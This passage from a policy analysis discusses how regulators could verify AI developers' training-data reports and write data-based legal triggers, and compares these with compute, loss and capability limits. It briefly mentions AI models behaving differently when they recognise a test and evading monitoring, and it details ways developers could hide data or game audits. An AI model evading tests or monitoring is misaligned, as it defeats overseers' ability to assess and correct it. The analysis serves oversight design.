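A model's memorisation of a document should jump in the segment of training where the developer claims to have used it. If the developer skipped the document, the memorisation gain will be like that of held-out text. Suppose 10% of held-out documents have a gain below some threshold. If 5% of the declared documents also fall below it, the developer can have skipped at most about half of the declared documents. For honest runs, this limit was close to the true share skipped, and the test distinguished them from runs that had skipped as little as 5% of the declared documents.

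Added data is harder to detect because the auditor has no copy of it to test. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added GitHub code equal to 5% of a single segment. The memorisation test did not detect the addition, but the parameters changed more than in neighbouring segments, and re-running the segment confirmed the discrepancy. A developer could hide the extra change by skipping an equal amount of declared data, but the test for skipped data should then detect the omission.

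The loss measurements take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. For a model at the European threshold, that is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the limit the American executive order set for training a whole biological model. If the training run has 1,000 segments, re-running each one adds another 0.1%.

The protocol could fail to detect the missing 0.1%. If the developer spread the undeclared corpus evenly, it would make up 0.1% of every segment, a fiftieth of the smallest addition in the experiments. The resulting difference might well be indistinguishable from hardware variation. If the developer put it all into 5 of 1,000 segments, re-running 20 random segments would have only about a 10% chance of including one of them, so the auditor would have to rely on noticing unusual movement in the parameters. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol would miss a modest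 amount of data added to a few segments.

Tests of the protocol used a 124-million-parameter model and published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Memorisation was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but weaker near the end of training. The protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot hash attempts that the model has not made yet. This is a serious gap now that reinforcement learning accounts for so much of the progress in leading models. A developer could pass every test of its pretraining data and still not disclose a set of hacking environments.

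### Cryptographic proofs

In principle, a developer could keep its data private by supplying a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that shows a calculation was done correctly but reveals nothing about the inputs. An auditor could then confirm that a model was trained on the data behind a published set of hashes without repeating any of the training.

Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the training itself. Choi and colleagues called general methods of this kind "impractically slow" in 2023 and designed their statistical tests as a substitute. In April 2026, Ansari still listed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms for governing AI, a group he expects to need 18 months to four years of research and then about four more years to come into wide use. A narrower use may come sooner. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests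 proving only that two hidden sets of parameters are within a given distance of each other, which is the final comparison in Choi and colleagues' protocol.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the model was trained on data matching a set of hashes, and a hash does not reveal whether a document is a recipe or a viral genome. Someone would still have to look at a sample of the data, or run an agreed classifier on all of it.

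### With inspectors on site

An inspector inside the company can look for data that the developer never declared. The training software has to read every document from some storage device, so the inspector could compare the devices connected to the cluster, and the number of bytes read from each, with the declared archive. A byte count can be exact, unlike an outside estimate of compute, so it could reveal an extra 60 gigabytes even though that is a tiny fraction of the total. This works only if the inspector can trust the counter, which is easier for auditors who are present during training than for those who receive logs afterwards.

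Research on inspections has concentrated on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include inspections at short notice, four include cryptographic proof of training, and three include re-running declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that continuous physical access, cameras, power and network measurements, and re-runs would together be enough to prevent violations at known sites. However, they consider only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles. They also assume that inspectors can shut a site down if doubts remain, a much stronger power than any data-reporting law would need or probably get.

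It treats undeclared sites as the main risk, because small ones look like ordinary buildings. The risk is greater for data. Restoring the viral knowledge that Maiwald and colleagues had filtered out of their protein models cost about $80 in computing, so a developer could do the same far from any inspected data center. An inspector at the main site would see an honest training run before the hidden step took place. A regulator would have to check that the released model is the one the inspected run produced, for example by comparing hashes of the parameters.

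Inspections also expose the developer's secrets. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The regulator would hold only hashes of the data and checkpoints, the developer would load the originals, and the cluster would run the tests and report the result. This would protect the data mix from theft, but both sides would first have to agree on the hardware and on every test.

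Employees may be the best source on a corpus that never reached the archive, because someone had to buy it, clean it and write the code that loaded it. An inspector who can interview them may quickly learn about data that no sample of the archive could reveal. Five of the eight proposals include protections for whistleblowers.

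## Writing a trigger that combines data and compute

Regulators can check only part of what developers report about their data, so a data trigger has to work even when some reports are incomplete or false. A light duty, such as giving notice and then testing the model, is therefore more suitable than a licence that depends on an unverifiable description of the data. Legislators could combine data with compute in at least four ways: lower the compute threshold for certain kinds of data, measure effective compute, require new tests when the data changes, or let officials designate models individually.

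### Four draft rules

In the draft sentences below, "the Office" is whichever regulator enforces the law, and the numbers are illustrative. A listed-data rule might read:

> A developer must notify the Office 30 days before training a model with more than 10^23 FLOP if the training data will include more than the scheduled amount of any scheduled data type.

One entry in the schedule could be 100 million nucleotides or amino acids from viruses that infect animals or people. This wording fixes two faults in the biological clause of the American executive order. The amount is absolute, so adding ordinary text to the training data makes no difference, and the count doesn't depend on how the developer splits data into tokens.

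However, officials can only list data they already suspect is dangerous, and the compute floor is hard to set. At the computing price in Maiwald and colleagues' filtering experiment, training their largest protein model would cost about $20,000, and 10^23 FLOP would cost about $330,000. A floor low enough to cover their model would also cover many ordinary university projects.

An effective-compute rule keeps a single threshold but adjusts each model's compute for the quality of its data and methods:

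> This Act applies to any model whose training compute, multiplied by the compute multiplier that the Office publishes for its data and methods, exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as data improves, and this rule would correct for that. But the Office would have to publish a table of multipliers and keep it current. It would also have to choose a base year, and that choice alone can move a model across the threshold.

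A change-of-data rule applies when a developer trains on something new:

> A developer must notify the Office before training a model on materially changed data, and must repeat the relevant safety tests before using or releasing the model.

The law would have to define a material change. Under one workable definition, a change is material if the developer has added a new modality, a scheduled subject, a stronger teacher model or a new class of reinforcement-learning environment since its last tested model. The rule could exempt models below 10^23 FLOP, counting the compute of any earlier model the developer started from. For a developer's first model, all the data would count as new.

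A designation rule leaves the decision to officials, much as Annex XIII of the EU AI Act does:

> The Office may apply this Act to a model after weighing its compute, data, modalities, test results and number of users, and must give the developer its reasons.

Only this rule could cover a danger that nobody had thought to list. But as with Annex XIII, the Office might never learn of the model, and the developer could not predict the decision.

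### When developers retest their own models

AI companies have already had to decide when a changed model needs new tests. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would repeat its full set of tests if a model's effective compute was at least four times that of the last fully tested model, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The executive responsible for the policy could also order the tests at any time.

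Anthropic planned to measure effective compute by a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks, such as coding and science. It would always compare the model with the last one tested, so nobody had to choose a base year. This measurement left out gains from fine-tuning, which Anthropic had no good way to measure, so it used elapsed time for those instead. It described how to measure effective compute as an open research question.

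The fourfold rule requires more frequent tests when progress is faster. The company's later policy gives an example in which compute and efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold rise in effective compute. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month rule would usually apply first. If progress were twice as fast, which the policy defines as an 81-fold rise in a year, the fourfold rule would require tests about every four months.

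Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes neither the fourfold rule nor the six-month one in its reporting schedule. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones with significantly greater risks. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

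Outsiders could check a fourfold threshold more easily than a judgement about significance. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, says the reports improve transparency but still rely largely on the company's statements about itself. Neither version of the policy makes new data a reason to retest. Training on a protein database could therefore give a model a new biological skill without prompting new tests, if the model's general scores hardly changed.

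The European Union has a similar arrangement in its Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer runs lighter tests at suitable points during development and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. It then monitors the model and repeats the full assessment before updating its Model Report, which is its explanation of the risks for the regulator.

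The Code's examples of suitable points include the passage of time, training compute and stages of development, but not a change of data. Further post-training can be a reason to update the report if it materially changes what the model can do. Developers of the most capable models must generally update their reports at least every six months.

A data report would help with one of the Code's exemptions. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a developer can skip independent outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The comparison is based partly on benchmark scores. A model trained on a new virology collection could match the earlier model on general benchmarks and still contain much more information about viruses. If the developer had to list what it had added to the training data, its claim of similar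 safety would be easier to challenge.

### Five hypothetical models

Five invented models show how the draft rules differ from one another and from a plain threshold of 10^26 FLOP:

- The large model has 400 billion parameters and learns from 50 trillion tokens, from the same sources as its predecessor. It takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the extra scale makes it good at hacking.
- The distilled model has 32 billion parameters and takes 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of a leading model's solutions to hacking tasks, and it learns to hack too.
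- The biology model has 20 billion parameters and learns from 5 trillion nucleotides, which takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The data includes human viruses, and the model can suggest dangerous changes to them.
- The speech model belongs to a language school that trains on recorded speech for the first time. It takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP and is harmless.
- The retrained model dates from 2024 and originally took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer spends another 2 × 10^24 on new environments for breaking into computer networks, which makes it dangerous.

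Suppose that, under the effective-compute rule, the Office's table gives the distilled model a multiplier of 10 and the other language models a multiplier of 2. The biology model gets no adjustment because no older DNA corpus exists for a fair comparison.

| Model | Plain compute | Listed data | Effective compute | Change of data | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, familiar data | Caught | **Missed** | Caught | **Missed** | Probably caught |
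| Small, distilled | **Missed** | **Missed** | **Missed** | Caught | Caught if the Office hears of it |
| Mid-sized biology | **Missed** | Caught | **Missed** | Caught | Caught if the Office hears of it |
| Harmless, new modality | Correctly exempt | Correctly exempt | Correctly exempt | **False alarm** | Probably exempt |
| Old, new environments | **Missed** | **Missed** | **Missed** | Caught | Caught if the Office hears of it |

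The effective-compute rule gives the same results as plain compute. The distilled model would need a multiplier of about 52 to exceed the threshold, and the retrained model would need about 3.1. A multiplier of 3.1 is plausible if the Office counts gains from reinforcement learning, but nobody publishes multipliers for sets of environments. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the retrained model without adjustment.

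Plain compute and the change-of-data rule together catch all four dangerous models, with one false alarm. This is the best pairing in the table, but false alarms would be far more common in practice than one in five, because real developers change their data constantly and mostly harmlessly. The results also assume that every developer reports honestly.

Legislators could prevent the false alarm by removing new modalities from the definition of a material change. The rule would then depend more on the schedule of subjects, and the first model trained on an unlisted kind of laboratory measurement would not trigger it.

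### Evasion

Suppose the schedule sets a limit of 100 million nucleotides from animal viruses, and a developer has 400 million. It could split them into five datasets of 80 million each and report that none exceeds the limit. The rule can prevent this by applying the limit to the total amount of data of the same type across datasets, training stages and related companies.

A developer could also add 80 million nucleotides to each of five successive models. No model would cross the limit if the law compared each one with the one before. If the law instead compared each one with the last tested model, the second addition would bring the total to 160 million and trigger the rule. Anthropic's fourfold rule also made the comparison with the last tested model. If each release had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, no single step would reach fourfold, but the fourth release after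 a full test would have about 5.1 times the effective compute of the tested model.

Relabelling is harder to prevent. A developer could label protein sequences as text, or have a model rewrite virology papers and label the result only as synthetic. The law should therefore define data by its content and treat a rewritten document as the same type as the original. But a model can generate text about virology from its training, with no original document to trace.

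Inspectors could look for mislabelled data by sampling the archive, but they could easily miss small collections. If each nucleotide is one token, 100 million nucleotides make up less than 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token training set. An inspector would need about 450,000 random picks for a 95% chance of finding any of them, compared with about 3,000 for a collection that makes up 0.1%. People could not check that many, but a program could scan the whole archive for DNA sequences, which are easy for it to recognise. A program would have much more trouble telling a dangerous virology protocol from a harmless one.

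A developer with poor records can truthfully say that it doesn't know of any listed data, so an exemption for unknown material would reward carelessness. The Office could instead treat a large amount of unknown data as a material change and require tests for the main hazards. That is somewhat unfair to a small company that bought chatbot conversations in good faith, but the company would only have to do a round of testing.

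Better records may come partly from companies' own security work. In its current policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development once its models can automate research. It would have AI search the logs for problems, including training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. An auditor could use those logs to check a company's report of changes to its training data, if the company kept them complete.

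### Burdens on small developers, scientists and regulators

A data trigger adds most for small developers, which existing laws are meant to spare. A $500 million revenue condition like California's would probably exempt the makers of the distilled and biology models. The Center for Data Innovation calls overly broad coverage a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. It also says that New York's law covered distilled models until the March 2026 amendments removed that provision and a $100 million floor on compute costs.

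The change-of-data rule counts the compute of the original model, so anyone who downloaded an open model trained with 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuned it on new material could have to report. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this by generally treating a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. Fine-tuning the distilled model in the example takes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.01% of its original compute, so a similar exemption would cover it too.

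An exemption by subject would work better. People who fine-tune someone else's model would have to report only if their data covered a scheduled subject, such as virology or network intrusion. A student who fine-tuned a model on poetry would not have to report, but the developer of the distilled model would.

For scientists, delay may matter more than paperwork. A 30-day wait would be a serious problem in an outbreak, when a laboratory might want to train on a new virus within days. The law could let researchers give notice on the day training starts if a health authority had declared an emergency. The compute floor would also exempt most exploratory work, since a laboratory usually tries many small models before training a large one. Small teams would still need help with the tests, so the Office could supply standard tests free of charge and run them on request.

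Whether a regulator could cope depends mainly on how many notices lead to a full evaluation. Suppose the Office gets 300 notices a year, an official takes four hours to sort each one, and a full evaluation takes 400 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year.

| Share of notices that lead to a full evaluation | Hours of work a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | Under 1 |
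| One in ten | 13,200 | About 8 |
| All | 121,200 | About 71 |

Most of the staff would need to be virologists, security researchers or other specialists, whom AI companies also want to hire. A rule that required an evaluation after every change in training data would probably fail for lack of specialists. A rule that let officials file most notices without further action could work with a small team, but only if the team could recognise the few that needed it.

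### Limits based on loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed setting limits on a result of training instead of its inputs. He argued that developers should use pretraining loss as a shared measure and agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

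Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss on OpenAI's test falls to about 0.68–0.70, but does not know what they will be. The proposal was still only an outline, and Davidmanheim reports that several people at OpenAI quickly answered criticism by saying it was not a specific proposal.

Loss has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it falls when better data makes training more efficient. A limit on loss therefore accounts for the gain without anyone having to estimate a multiplier. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considered loss much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

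In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied with three objections. The most important is that pretraining loss does not include what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures from Kaplan's article, which compare the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability score |
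|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. It would also have treated Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet alike, despite their rising capability scores.

Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the measure. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, a company could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that can never write the letter Z. It would have infinite loss on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could easily and deliberately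 worsen it on a known test text.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warns that a company could spend the waiting time finding better training methods, then make a large advance as soon as the others agreed to move on.

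Ivanov measured how much progress a limit on loss would not capture, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is about 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models.

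On this estimate, even a perfectly enforced limit would only halve the speed of progress. The effect could be weaker, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. Ivanov also doubts that results from open models necessarily apply to the leading closed ones. Still, the estimate suggests that a limit on loss would slow progress somewhat, which a reader might doubt from the comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 alone.

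A loss limit also depends on the text used to measure loss. Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and other text, which suggests that the choice matters little for general ability. It matters much more for a narrow skill. For example, OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and training on a large collection of viral genomes might not change that figure. Reports of new subjects and environments would complement a loss limit by covering the specialised data and reinforcement learning it leaves out.

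Kaplan would keep loss as a measure alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last three are closer to what regulators worry about, but most require a finished or nearly finished model.

### Testing the model or regulating the company

The Center for Data Innovation would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write its proposed capability-based definition. The EU already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which academics and other experts wrote in 2025 at the governor's request, also recommended combining compute with other measures rather than using it alone.

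A capability rule could use a general index. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models gain about 14 points a year on its index. A law that covered every model within 14 points of the leader would cover roughly the past year's progress, and would not go out of date as models improved. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks. This helps when developers run different tests, but the law would have to specify the subset. Otherwise, a developer could report only the tests on which its model did badly.

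In the example, a general index would probably catch the large model and might catch the retrained one. It would be much less useful for the biology model, which cannot answer most of the questions. Tests for specific dangers suit such models better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which beginners try to complete a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps.

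A good test of a model is far better evidence of danger than any fact about its training data. But testers can only run it once the model exists, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Pachocki expects the next generation of models to be more aware of being tested.

Legislators could also regulate companies instead of classifying individual models. A law might require any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research to report on all its models every six months. Anthropic's Risk Reports already work roughly this way, covering several models at once on a schedule. A company would not have to decide whether a change in data was material, and it could not avoid the rule by splitting a training run or moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

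Outside review would make such reports more reliable. Anthropic's current policy requires it only when a report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review at other times. A law could require outside review of every report.

A company-based rule can miss dangerous models made by small developers. If a large company made the large and retrained models, and small groups made the distilled and biology models, the rule would catch only the first two of these four dangerous models. A data rule covers the other two best, so company-based reporting for the largest developers and subject-based notices for everyone else would overlap very little.

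### What a data notice could still add

The main benefit of a data notice is that it gives the regulator more time to prepare. Suppose a developer decides in January to train on a large collection of virology protocols and expects to finish the model in June. Under a capability rule, the regulator may first hear about the model in June, when the developer wants to release it. With a notice in January, the regulator has five months to choose a test, find a suitable laboratory and recruit beginners for an attack simulation. Preparation can be slow and expensive, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they built their biology test.

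The notice would also suggest what to test:

| New data | A reasonable test |
|---|---|
| Viral sequences | Predicting how mutations affect viral proteins |
| Virology protocols | Troubleshooting laboratory work, with and without the model |
| Environments for breaking into networks | Attacking an isolated practice network |
| Outputs of a stronger model | The dangerous tasks on which the teacher did best |
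| Recorded speech | Imitating a particular person's voice |

Without such a notice, the regulator might use only general tests, which would have missed the recent Claude models' skill at predicting bacterial proteins. That skill may be harmless, but a similar skill with human viruses might not be.

Notices could also supply the missing evidence on how often new data precedes a jump in ability, provided the Office recorded each change before the test results came in. After a few years, the Office could remove data types that had produced only false alarms and lower the limits for those that had repeatedly preceded a jump. Legislators could make these revisions more likely by having the rule expire after, say, four years unless they renewed it.

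A developer that reports no new data should still have to run the general tests. The large model in the example learned to hack from the same sources as its predecessor, so its developer would have had nothing to report.
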